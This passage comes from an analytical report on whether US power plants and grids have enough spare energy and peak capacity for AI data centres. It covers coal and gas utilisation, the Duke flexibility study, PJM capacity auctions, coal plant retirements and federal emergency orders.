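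**Old units.** Age is a more serious problem. Coal plants ran at an average of at least 65 percent of capacity in the late 1990s, but the fleet was a generation younger then. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has little reason to spend money on keeping it reliable, and running it harder could cause more breakdowns. If coal plants can now sustain at most 60 percent, their contribution falls from 28 GW to 19 GW.

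Combined-cycle plants are ageing too. About half of the capacity in service in 2023 dated from 2000 to 2006, according to the American Public Power Association's *Average Utilization Rate for Combined-Cycle Natural Gas Turbine Plants Rises*. In 2022, units from 2010 or later ran at an average of 64 percent of capacity, compared with 55 percent for units from 2000 to 2009 and 35 percent for units from the 1990s. Older units burn more fuel for each unit of electricity, so operators call on them later, and their lower averages don't prove that they cannot run harder. But if the whole fleet could average only 64 percent, like the newest units, the extra gas generation would fall from 30 GW to 15 GW. With the lower coal figure, the total for gas and coal would be 34 GW.

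**Air permits.** Some permits limit how many hours a plant may run or how much it may emit. A limit of 1,000 hours a year, for example, would cap a plant's capacity factor at about 11 percent. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Reuters that clean air rules had kept many peaking plants from running more often. These permits reduce the total only slightly, because it excludes peaking plants, but they make the further 22 GW from peaking plants much harder to obtain.

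**Winter gas supply.** Homes and businesses burn a lot of gas for heating in cold weather, and their suppliers usually have priority on the pipelines. Many power plants depend on whatever pipeline capacity is left. How much extra gas they could get in winter varies by region and by day. As a rough allowance, if none of the extra gas generation were available from December to February, it would fall by about a quarter, or 4 GW, bringing the total down to 30 GW.

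**Coal deliveries.** Raising coal plants' utilisation from 48.7 to 65 percent would require a third more coal. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) for August puts stocks at 102 million tons, enough to run most plants for about 120 days at their average rate of use with no new deliveries. If normal deliveries continued and the stockpile supplied only the extra third, it would last a little less than a year. After that, mines and railways would have to supply a third more coal than they do now. They supplied a larger fleet of about 211 GW as recently as 2021, but they may not be able to restore those deliveries quickly. Stocks also vary by region, and plants in the South that burn subbituminous coal, a lower-grade coal mined mostly in the West, had only 79 days' worth.

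**Fuel cost.** Running more expensive plants raises the price of electricity but does not reduce how much they can produce. In September 2026, the fuel for a megawatt-hour cost about $24 for a typical gas plant at the Henry Hub price, the main American benchmark, and about $36 for a plant burning Appalachian coal, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) for that month. EIA gives the comparison only as an illustration, since delivery costs and contracts differ. An H100 and its supporting equipment use about 15 MWh a year, so switching from gas to coal at these prices would add less than $200 to the annual fuel cost. AI companies can easily afford that, and it is small compared with the value the chip loses each year. Other customers may not want to pay more for electricity, particularly if data centres raise the market price for everyone.

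**Distance.** Power lines cannot carry all of the spare energy to data centres. This loss is hard to express as a national figure, because the spare capacity on a line changes from hour to hour and developers can choose where to build new data centres. The best available evidence comes from comparing regions in a model.

| Assumptions | Coal | Combined-cycle gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of 65% for coal and 70% for gas | 28 GW | 30 GW | 58 GW |
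| Factors of 60% and 64%, to allow for old units | 19 GW | 15 GW | 34 GW |
| No extra gas generation for three winter months | 19 GW | 11 GW | 30 GW |

The most cautious total, 30 GW, amounts to about 260 TWh a year before subtracting anything for distance or coal deliveries. Data centres would need more than that by 2030 in Smith and colleagues' central case, but less in their low case.

### EIA's high-demand case for 2027

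EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) models what would happen if electricity demand grew faster than the agency expected. EIA increased its forecast growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by 50% in regions with many data centres, and by one percentage point elsewhere. It left the supply of power plants unchanged, since companies were unlikely to complete any more by the end of 2027. It also assumed power plants would pay $0.50 more per million British thermal units for gas, which adds about $3.50 to the fuel cost of a megawatt-hour from a new combined-cycle plant.

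The table shows how much generation would change between 2025 and 2027.

| | EIA's normal forecast | High-demand case | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in Texas | +68 TWh | +105 TWh | 37 TWh |
| Gas elsewhere | −39 TWh | +18 TWh | 57 TWh |
| Coal, whole country | −68 TWh | −37 TWh | 31 TWh |
| Total | −39 TWh | +86 TWh | 125 TWh |

The extra 125 TWh averages 14 GW, less than half of the most cautious estimate of spare energy. Coal plants would generate less in 2027 than in 2025 even with the faster growth. If the coal fleet stayed at 170 GW, its capacity factor would be about 47 percent. In the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and Southeast, coal would provide more than half of the additional generation because coal plants there could run more.

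EIA concluded that most regions could meet the higher demand. Outside Texas, the average wholesale price in 2027 would be only $2.10 per MWh above the normal forecast of $48. In Texas it would be $37 higher, an increase of 79 percent. The Texas grid has few connections to the rest of the country, so its customers cannot draw on spare coal plants in Ohio or Georgia. The price increase would come largely from late-summer hours when demand is high, wind output is low and the grid has to use its most expensive plants.

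For most of the country, these results are good evidence against a shortage of annual energy through 2027. They cannot show whether data centres would get their grid connections in time, because EIA assumed that the additional demand would reach the grid. EIA also tested only a moderately faster rate of growth over two years, and the largest increases in data centre demand may come later.

### Have the plants run harder since 2024?

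Coal plants ran harder in 2025, generating 433.8 TWh from January to July, 16 percent more than the 374.5 TWh they generated in the same months of 2024, according to Argus Media. Over the whole year, coal generation rose by 13 percent and gas generation fell by 4 percent, according to an EIA report covered by Utility Dive. Coal plants generated about 730 TWh in 2025 and gas plants about 1,700 TWh, so that means about 84 TWh more from coal and 71 TWh less from gas. Together, they generated only about 13 TWh more than in 2024, although rounding in the percentages makes this uncertain by around 10 TWh either way. Total generation rose by roughly 130 TWh, so coal and gas supplied about a tenth of the increase.

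Operators mostly replaced gas with coal, whereas a year-round shortage of electricity should have made them run both fleets harder. Inside Climate News' *Coal Is Rising Along with Solar in the U.S. Power System* quotes Michael Goggin of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, who called a large rise in the price of gas the main driver in the first half of 2025. Growing gas exports had helped push the price up. In 2012 and again in 2015, cheaper gas raised the average capacity factor of combined-cycle plants by more than seven percentage points. In today's fleet, a seven-point change would equal about 18 GW, nearly four times the increase in data centres' average use in 2025.

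Data centres' electricity use rose by about 42 TWh, on Smith and colleagues' estimates. Even if coal had supplied all of that, it would explain only half of the 84 TWh increase in coal generation. Coal probably supplied much less. In EIA's high-demand case, it provides a quarter of the extra generation, which here would be about 10 TWh, or an eighth of coal's increase. This estimate is crude, because fuel prices may have favoured coal more in 2025 than they do in the model, but it suggests that fuel prices and weather mattered more than AI.

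Bittle attributes more of the rise in coal power to data centres in *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal*, a report for the news organisation Grist. He notes that nearly every state outside the West generated more coal power in 2025 than in 2024. Output almost doubled in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of AI data centres, and rose in nearby Pennsylvania and West Virginia. These locations suggest that data centres contributed but don't prove it, because the three states share a regional grid whose operator chooses which plants to run across all or part of 13 states. A coal plant in Virginia may run more because gas has become expensive, even if local demand hasn't changed. Virginia also has few coal plants left, so doubling their output adds little to the national total.

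Bittle's account of the coal plants that the federal government has ordered to stay available is better supported. These plants ran less than before because cheaper electricity was still available. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, for example, generated less in each of three successive quarters than in the same quarter a year earlier. Federal orders therefore do not explain the rise in coal generation.

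Figures for the summer of 2026 look more like a general rise in demand. American plants generated 6.8 percent more electricity in August than a year earlier, and 7.2 percent more in September. Gas and coal generation each rose in most regions in both months. Expensive gas is an unlikely explanation this time, since the Henry Hub price in August was the lowest in twelve months.

Weather explains much of the rise. Forty-five states needed more cooling than in August 2025, and the standard measure of that need was 72 percent higher in Maryland and Rhode Island. According to EIA, August electricity sales to homes rose by 7.9 percent, or about 12 TWh, while sales to commercial customers, the group that includes most data centres, rose by 5.1 percent, or about 7 TWh. Industrial sales fell slightly, and homes accounted for around two thirds of the net increase. Shops and offices also need more cooling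 in hot weather, so data centres cannot account for all of the commercial growth.

EIA reports that the West was the only region where total generation fell in September, and attributes the fall to cooler weather in California and the Pacific Northwest. Data centres in the West were still growing, but the weather had a larger effect.

EIA does not expect coal plants to keep running harder. It forecasts that coal's share of generation will fall from 17 percent in 2025 to 14 percent in 2027 as renewable output grows, while gas stays at 40 percent, according to the Arizona Daily Star. EIA's *Natural gas for power generation flat this summer* (May 2026) forecast that gas plants would generate about as much that summer as the summer before, despite a 2 percent rise in demand. That forecast may have been too low because August and September were hot. For the summer of 2027, EIA expected power plants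 to burn a record amount of gas.

### What a low capacity factor proves

A low capacity factor shows that a plant could have generated more energy over the year, but not when it could have done so. For example, two 1,000 MW plants would both have a capacity factor of 50 percent if one produced 500 MW day and night and the other produced 1,000 MW from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. and then shut down. Each would leave 4.4 TWh a year unused, but on a hot afternoon only the first could supply another 500 MW, because the second would already be at full output.

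Real coal plants often behave like a mixture of the two. According to EIA, before gas became cheap, operators ran them close to full output during busy hours and, in areas with plenty of coal or nuclear capacity, near their minimum overnight. Overnight energy suits data centres better than it suits most customers, because data centres use electricity around the clock. But a new data centre also needs power in the afternoon. If the local plants are already at full output then, it must draw on other plants or batteries, or switch off.

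## Is there spare capacity in the hours of highest demand?

Most American grids entered the summer of 2026 with enough dependable capacity for a normal peak. The clearest sign of trouble is that PJM has failed to secure as much capacity as it wants for either of the two years starting in June 2027. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the data centres of Northern Virginia. How serious the shortfall is depends partly on demand forecasts and partly on whether data centres will switch off for a few dozen hours a year.

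### The year's hours in order of demand

A load duration curve ranks the 8,760 hours of a year from highest to lowest demand. It usually falls steeply at first because extreme heat or cold pushes demand to its maximum for only a few hours.

Suppose a grid's plants can dependably supply 100 GW after the operator has set aside a reserve for breakdowns. The table divides the year into four blocks of hours and shows what happens when data centres add a constant 10 or 20 GW of demand.

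| Hours a year | Demand | Unused capacity | With 10 GW of data centres | With 20 GW of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 GW | 0 GW | 10 GW short | 20 GW short |
| 450 | 90 GW | 10 GW | Just enough | 10 GW short |
| 3,500 | 60 GW | 40 GW | 30 GW to spare | 20 GW to spare |
| 4,760 | 40 GW | 60 GW | 50 GW to spare | 40 GW to spare |

Without the data centres, demand averages 51 GW. The plants could generate another 430 TWh a year, but for 50 hours of the year they have no spare capacity. Serving 10 GW of data centres without interruption would require another 10 GW of plants, which would run for 50 hours a year. Or the data centres could switch off for those 50 hours and lose 0.6 percent of the electricity they would otherwise use.

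The next 10 GW is much harder to fit in. With 20 GW, the data centres would have to switch off completely for 50 hours and halve their power use for another 450, which would reduce their electricity use by 3.1 percent.

### How much the Duke study found

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, made the same kind of calculation for real grids. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each area. Together they serve 95 percent of peak demand in the continental United States. On average, their demand over the year was 53 percent of their peak, close to the 51 percent in the example.

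For each area, Norris and colleagues took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand of the nine years as the most the grid could serve in those seasons. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as electricity the new customers would have to give up. They worked out how large the new load could be before these cuts exceeded a chosen share of the most electricity the load could use in a year.

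| Share of annual use given up | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are shallow. Giving up 0.5 percent of annual use equals switching off completely for 44 hours. Spread over 177 hours, the cut averages about a quarter of the new customers' load. They could keep at least half of their load in 88 percent of the affected hours, and would have to cut more than half in the remaining hours, about 22 a year. Some industrial customers already accept similar terms. Two Californian utilities have programmes that can interrupt a customer for up to 180 hours a year.

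The 76 GW available at the lowest limit would cover most of the 40 to 80 GW that American data centres may add to peak demand from 2027 through 2030. But some of this spare capacity is outside the areas where developers want to build. At the 0.5 percent limit, PJM could take 18 GW, MISO (which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South) 15 GW, and Texas only 10 GW.

### What the 98 GW leaves out

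Norris and colleagues warn against concluding from their study that the country can do without new peaking plants or a larger grid. Some readers have nonetheless taken it to mean that existing grids can handle the AI boom. A commentary quoted on the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* news page describes the study as a strategy to meet nearly 100 GW of projected demand from AI and data centres with existing capacity.

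Their biggest omission is transmission. They assume that electricity can flow freely within each area, but a data centre that never adds to the regional peak could still overload the lines around it. According to NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026), for example, Texas as a whole is at normal risk, but the lines into its far west may reach their limits when demand is high, the wind is weak and the sun has set. Operators there have procedures for cutting off customers without their agreement if necessary.

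The study also uses past demand to estimate what the plants can supply. Norris and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low, because planners build a reserve above the highest peak they expect. The estimate could instead be too high where owners have since closed plants. The study does not check either possibility against a list of plants, and it ignores the time plants need to start up and change their output.

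Peak demand is also becoming a less reliable guide to when a grid is most at risk. In Texas the riskiest hour in the summer of 2026 was 9 p.m., when solar panels produce nothing, even though demand is usually higher earlier in the day. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this problem too. They argue that, despite these limitations, the potential is large enough to deserve further research even if they have overstated it.

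Other new demand would also use this headroom. If new factories and electric heating raise the peak by 30 GW and cannot switch off, they leave less room for flexible data centres. Demand from customers other than data centres may well grow by more than that before 2030. The 98 GW is therefore best read as an estimate of how much flexible demand the grid of early 2025 could take on if no other demand grew.

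### Can data centres cut their draw?

An operator can pause training, move work to another site, slow the chips down or reduce cooling for an hour. It can also switch to batteries or backup generators and keep all its chips running.

There are few published measurements of how much load data centres can shed. Norris and colleagues cite field studies from 2012 in which data centres could typically shed 10 percent within 6 to 15 minutes. In the Duke calculation, a cut of that size is enough in only 29 percent of the affected hours, and a 25 percent cut is enough in 60 percent. Google has postponed non-urgent computing when grids were under stress in places including Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. A cryptocurrency miner in Texas has at times cut its load by 95 percent, and in one month it earned more from demand response (payments for using less electricity) than from mining Bitcoin. The miner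 is weak evidence of what AI companies would accept, because an AI company has more to lose by switching off.

Large numbers of data centres can cut their demand on the grid deeply and quickly, but operators would need to control the speed of the cuts. NERC describes an accident in the eastern United States in which about 1,500 MW of demand suddenly disappeared, mainly because data centres and similar customers switched to backup power. Generators were then producing too much, which raised the grid's frequency and voltage.

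Short cuts in power use have a small direct cost. Under the 2024 guess about its depreciation, an H100 loses about $40 of its value during 44 idle hours. Waiting a full year for a connection after the chip has been delivered costs 200 times as much. Large customers in Texas have another incentive to cut their use, because one charge depends on how much electricity they draw at the seasonal peaks. According to Norris and colleagues, this charge may make up more than 30 percent of a customer's annual bill. For an H100, that would be more than $500 a year.

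These figures are based on the assumption that turning off a quarter of the chips loses a quarter of the work, but a training run whose chips all work in step may have to stop completely. Inference is harder to postpone because users are waiting for answers, and Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that it accounts for 60 percent of the energy an AI model uses in a year. Data centres have rarely taken part in demand response because their contracts with customers penalise interruptions and many buildings house several companies that would have to agree. The payments were also too small to justify the trouble, but a grid connection that comes a year earlier is a much stronger incentive.

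Batteries would avoid the loss of computing. The Nicholas Institute's *Three Key Takeaways* (2025) notes that ordinary short-duration batteries can cover cuts of about two hours. A 1 GW data centre would need about 2.1 GWh of storage to disconnect completely for an average event, but much more for the longest event of the year, which is the one that matters to planners. Life:Powered, an advocacy group, reports in *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* that Texas grid batteries averaged only about 6 percent of their rated output during the worst night of a storm in January 2026. It argues that the batteries would have run out if demand had been above 80 GW instead of 70 to 75 GW.

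Backup generators can run for longer, but air pollution rules restrict their use. Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* reports that, in an emergency, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order data centres to switch to their generators as a last resort. That would protect other customers, but it would not by itself get a data centre connected sooner.

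### Rules that reward flexibility

Texas has gone furthest in offering faster connections to customers that can cut their use. In 2022 ERCOT introduced an interim process for large customers that wanted to connect within two years. It also proposed to treat those with controllable demand as flexible in its connection studies, which might let them connect more megawatts. A more recent example is the 760 MW campus that must cut its use when ERCOT tells it to. In California, the utility PG&E is piloting faster connections for some large customers if they reduce their use when the local grid is full.

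National rules are less advanced. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, to standardise how large customers connect. The Nicholas Institute says the notice of proposed rules leaves many critical questions open. PJM is also discussing what it calls "connect and manage", which generally means connecting customers before the grid can serve them in every hour and limiting the power they draw when it can't.

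Flexible computing has already affected planning in Texas. NERC's forecast of the state's peak demand for summer 2026, excluding demand that customers had agreed to cut, was 4.5 percent lower than a year earlier. NERC attributes the fall to a new model based on customers' actual behaviour at peak times and to more demand response from large computing sites. This is the best evidence that such sites will switch off in practice. However, NERC does not separate AI data centres from cryptocurrency mines, and the mines may account for much of the effect.

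### What reserve margins show

A grid's reserve margin is its dependable capacity beyond expected peak demand, expressed as a percentage of that demand. Grids need one because plants break down and the weather is sometimes worse than planners expect. American planners commonly aim for a margin that would leave the grid short of power on no more than one day in ten years.

By this measure, supply improved in 2026. NERC found that all 23 areas it assesses in the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico had enough resources for normal summer conditions. Companies had added more than 58 GW of capacity over the year, while the sum of the areas' peak demands had risen by about 11 GW. This comparison overstates the improvement because 30.5 GW of the new capacity was solar, which NERC expected to supply only 16.4 GW at peak. Still, ReliabilityFirst's *Summer Reliability Assessment* put PJM's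 summer margin at 26.2 percent, against a requirement of 18.6 percent. New England was closer to its requirement, with a margin of 14 percent against a required 13 percent.

The official figures may even understate spare capacity. They leave out coal and gas plants that federal emergency orders have kept open, according to Foley's *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print*. *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, 2026), a critique from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, argues that every region had more reserves than its target, even in extreme conditions. Its total includes new plants that are likely to connect and imports that neighbouring grids have not promised to deliver. Counting the new plants is reasonable, since Grid Strategies finds that additions have exceeded NERC's expectations year after year. The imports are less certain because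 a heat wave can leave neighbouring grids short at the same time.

However, old plants are becoming less dependable. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports NERC's finding that the energy unavailable from coal plants rose by 39.8 TWh in 2025, and from gas plants by 19.1 TWh. Together, these increases equal a constant loss of 6.7 GW. Coal plants ran harder that year, which may have caused some of the extra breakdowns.

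Winter is harder, because solar panels produce little and power plants compete with heating for gas. NERC expects the grid to be in a better position in the winter of 2026–27 than a year earlier. But parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could run short if extreme weather coincides with problems on power lines or gas pipelines, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026). Life:Powered calculates that ERCOT's winter reserve margin will fall from 10.1 percent to 6.7 percent if batteries supply the same share of their capacity as ERCOT assumed last winter. ERCOT has raised that assumption from 26 to 58 percent, which keeps the margin steady.

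NERC projects that PJM's margin will fall from nearly 30 percent in 2026 to about 14 percent in 2030, and MISO's from 11 to 4 percent, according to Kearney and McLaughlin's *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*. The projections use data from mid-2025, when NERC expected summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW over ten years, 69 percent more than in its previous forecast. NERC had tried to exclude speculative projects, and one of its directors, John Moura, said "we're taking quite a bit of a haircut", according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Even so, by May 2026 several areas had lowered their short-term forecasts because large customers were connecting more slowly than expected.

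### PJM's capacity auctions

A reserve margin is a planner's estimate, but a capacity auction shows what a grid has to pay for the reserve. PJM pays power plant owners to keep their plants available for when it needs them, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Customers that promise to cut their demand can earn the same payment. Prices are in dollars per megawatt per day, so at $325 a plant with 1 GW of credited capacity earns about $119 million a year.

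The prices and margins below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year begins in June.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Reserve margin secured | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | 22.4% | 16.0% |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | 23.3% | 15.5% |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | 21.5% | 14.7% |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 19.9% | 14.9% |
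| 2023/24 | $34.13 | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Before each capacity auction, PJM sets the price it will pay at each level of reserves, which is higher when reserves are low. Owners offer their plants at the lowest price they will accept. When there are more plants than PJM needs, it does not buy from the ones that are expensive to keep open, and the price settles near what a cheaper plant needs to stay open. In the auction for 2024/25, 8.5 GW of credited capacity went unsold. In the auction for the following year, only 1.0 GW did, and the price rose ninefold. Because these auctions pay for availability and not for energy, the increase points to a shortage at peak. That is compatible with the region's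 coal plants having spare output over the year as a whole.

PJM's capacity auction fell 6.5 GW short of its target for 2027/28, the first shortfall since the auctions began in 2007, and 6.8 GW short for 2028/29. PJM says a shortfall means it would run with slimmer reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that it will be unable to serve its customers. Installed capacity of 6.2 GW stayed out of the 2028/29 auction, some of it because it would not be available all year.

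PJM agreed a cap and a floor on prices with the region's governors and FERC, so the last three prices understate the scarcity. PJM estimates that without them the price for 2028/29 would have been $554.72, and $776.69 in the area around Chicago, though owners might have made different offers without the cap. The cap explains very little of the immediate shortfall, because almost everything on offer sold. Without it, PJM would have bought only 77 MW more from the same offers. However, the cap may have discouraged companies from building plants, and the auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades.

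Even a higher price could not have produced many new plants in time. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, and a gas plant usually takes longer than 23 months to build.

PJM raised its target reserve margin from 14.9 percent for 2023/24 to 20 percent for 2027/28. The margin it secured for 2028/29 would almost have met the older target, although the figures are not strictly comparable. Starting with 2025/26, PJM also changed how it credits plants and demand response. Demand response on offer fell by 14 percent that year in actual megawatts, but by 40 percent in credited megawatts. Part of the sudden rise in price may therefore reflect stricter crediting of existing resources rather than a loss of resources. The scarcity can still be real, since a plant that freezes in a winter storm can't supply power at peak.

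**Forecasts.** PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, and large new customers account for most of the latest increase. According to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), forecast peak demand for 2028/29 is 165,954 MW. PJM multiplies this by 0.9401 to get the amount of credited capacity it needs. Dividing the shortfall by the same factor gives the amount of demand that caused it:

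6,831 ÷ 0.9401 = 7,266 MW

The shortfall would disappear if peak demand were 4.4 percent lower than forecast, or if about 7.3 GW of data centres in the forecast could reliably switch off whenever PJM ran short.

High prices have not yet produced that kind of flexibility. Between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2028/29, the price rose elevenfold, but the demand response offered fell by 17 percent, from 9,321 to 7,714 MW before crediting. Many of the data centres in the forecast are not running yet, and their owners may prefer to offer flexibility in exchange for an earlier connection instead of selling it in an auction. Until they do either, PJM has to plan as if they will draw power at the peak.

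## Are coal plants still closing, and what does that show?

American coal plants are still closing, but in 2025 their owners retired less capacity than in any year since 2010. Both facts are weaker evidence than they look about whether power is scarce enough to hold back AI. Owners can have good reasons to close a plant even during a shortage, so continued closures don't rule one out. The slowdown doesn't establish a shortage either, because federal emergency orders stopped more than half of the closures that failed to happen in 2025.

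### Planned and actual closures

At the start of 2025, owners planned to close 8.5 GW of coal capacity that year. According to EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026), they retired 2.6 GW, postponed 4.8 GW and cancelled the closure of the other 1.1 GW. They also cancelled 1.2 GW of closures due in 2027 and delayed one plant's closure from 2026 to 2029. Retirements had already slowed, from 13.7 GW in 2022 to 4.0 GW in 2024. EIA puts the average for the ten years before that at 9.8 GW a year.

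The country gave up even less capacity than the 2.6 GW that closed. The Intermountain plant in Utah accounted for 1.8 GW of that total, and a 1 GW combined-cycle gas plant opened on the same site in late 2025. The other three closures, in Delaware, Arizona and Iowa, totalled 0.8 GW.

Owners began 2026 with plans to retire 6.4 GW of coal capacity, nearly 4 percent of the fleet. Six plants account for more than half of this (3.5 GW), and their owners had postponed closing them from 2025 to 2026, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026). Four are now under Department of Energy emergency orders that last until at least mid-December, and the owners of the other two have since chosen later dates. Unless the department lets some of the orders lapse in December, no more than 2.9 GW of the planned 6.4 GW can close in 2026. A single unit,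 Cumberland 2 in Tennessee, makes up 1.2 GW of that.

Figures for actual closures in 2026 are less clear. North American Clean Energy reports that coal capacity had fallen by 3.5 GW as of 1 May, probably over the previous twelve months. EIA's list includes 1.8 GW that closed between May and December 2025, which would leave about 1.7 GW for the first four months of 2026. Some of that could be plants that switched to gas.

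Many coal plants are still scheduled to close in later years. About 36.3 GW, a fifth of the fleet, is due to retire by 2030, according to *U.S. Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements Slowed in 2025, Future is Uncertain* (Egan, 2026). S&P Global (2025) expects closures to peak at 13.7 GW in 2028 and the fleet to shrink to about 112 GW by 2035, down from 275 GW at the start of 2015. Power Magazine reports that nearly 60 percent of the closures planned through 2028 are in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, where MISO and PJM run most of the grid.

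At the coal fleet's 2025 capacity factor, those 36.3 GW of plants would generate about 155 TWh a year. They matter more for meeting peak demand. Data centres may add 40 to 80 GW of demand by 2030, and keeping all the plants open would nearly cover the low end of that range, before allowing for breakdowns.

The Department of Energy gives a much larger figure for the closures that owners have called off. Its *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest* (2026) claims that more than 17 GW of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025. EIA says owners had planned to close half that amount that year, so the figure presumably includes closures due in later years.

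### Who kept the plants open

EIA names eight plants that owners had meant to close, in whole or in part, during 2025 and did not.

| Plant | Capacity | Why it did not close in 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 1,331 MW | Emergency order, May 2025 | Order lasts until 12 February 2027 |
| R.M. Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | 722 MW | Emergency order, December 2025 | Order lasts until 18 December |
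| Centralia 2, Washington | 670 MW | Emergency order, December 2025 | Department renewed the order in September; owner plans to convert the unit to gas in 2028 |
| Craig 1, Colorado | 427 MW | Emergency order, December 2025 | Order lasts until the end of the year |
| F.B. Culley 2, Indiana | 90 MW | Emergency order, December 2025 | Order lasts until 18 December |
| Brandon Shores, Maryland | 1,273 MW | Operator's decision | Closure postponed beyond 2026 |
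| South Oak Creek 7 and 8, Wisconsin | 616 MW | Operator's decision | Closure postponed again, at least into 2027 |
| Comanche 2, Colorado | 335 MW | Operator's decision, with regulators' approval | Closure now due in 2028 |

The orders account for 3.2 GW at five plants, or 55 percent of the 5.9 GW that stayed open. Operators' own decisions account for the rest, including 2.2 GW at the other three plants and about 0.4 GW at a plant that EIA does not name. The eight plants' combined capacity exceeds the 4.8 GW that EIA counts as postponed by exactly the size of Centralia 2, so EIA apparently counts that unit's closure as cancelled.

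The best-documented of these decisions had little to do with AI. Comanche 3, a larger unit next to Comanche 2, broke down in August 2025. S&P Global reports that Colorado's regulators let Comanche 2 run for another year because this would cost less than buying replacement power on the spot market. Comanche 3 returned to service in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Federal government issues emergency order defying Colorado's plan to shut down*, yet Comanche 2 is now due to close in 2028. (CBS News also lists Comanche among the plants under federal orders, which conflicts with the accounts of EIA and S&P Global.)

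A delayed closure can also reflect a shortage of transmission rather than generation. A grid operator may pay an owner to keep a plant open until new lines can bring in power from elsewhere.

The link to data centres is mostly indirect. The Department of Energy gives demand from large data centres in northern Indiana as one of several reasons for its latest Schahfer order. Core Natural Resources, a coal mining company, told investors in November 2025 that growing data centre demand had led utilities to sign longer coal contracts. Steve Piper, an analyst at S&P Global, points to the difficulty of building replacements, and thinks it is logical for an owner to keep an old plant until the new one is ready. The turbine maker GE Vernova had orders for delivery as late as 2031, and its competitor Siemens Energy was typically taking four years to deliver. This would be a shortage of generating equipment,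 caused partly by data centres.

### The emergency orders in court

The Department of Energy issued 21 orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act between 1977 and 2024, each in response to a short crisis such as a heat wave, flood or hurricane, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. In the last two years it has issued 61, many of them renewals. It has used these orders to keep seven plants open past their closing dates: the five coal plants in the table, the Eddystone gas and oil plant in Pennsylvania, and a coal plant in Florida mentioned in The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026).

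Power Magazine's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) reports that the grid operators had approved the first two closures after finding no reliability problem, MISO for Campbell in March 2022 and PJM later for Eddystone. Neither operator asked for an emergency order. But PJM had become worried about plants closing while demand grew, and it publicly supported the Eddystone order once DOE issued it.

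On 11 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled that the first Campbell order was unlawful. The court defined an emergency as a risk to the grid that requires an immediate response from the Department of Energy specifically, because the responsible state has not acted and will not act in time. The danger itself need not be immediate. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now.

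The Department had given two reasons for the order, and the court rejected both. The first was a possible shortage in the summer of 2025. But the NERC report the Department relied on had found that MISO had "adequate anticipated resources" for normal peaks, and the Department acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity for the summer. The second reason was that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The court said that states and grid operators routinely handle such risks in their planning.

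The ruling struck down an order that had already expired and did not cancel the later ones. Courts have paused the challenges to the other plants' orders until they resolve the Campbell case (Mondaq, *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*). The Department has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supports the request (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*), while Michigan and environmental groups oppose it (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). Meanwhile, the Department issued a seventh order for Campbell on 14 November.

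The ruling shows that the Department had not demonstrated a specific shortage in 2025, so the orders are weak evidence that one existed. The ruling does not establish that the Midwest has enough power, because the court was deciding what the law allows.

### Campbell as a test case

Campbell is the best plant for testing the Department's case because it has been under orders the longest. Its owner, Consumers Energy, announced the closure in 2021, and Michigan's regulators approved the plan in 2022. A campaigner quoted in WVPE's *Trump administration issues third order to keep west Michigan coal plant running* (2025) said closing it would have saved $600 million through 2040.

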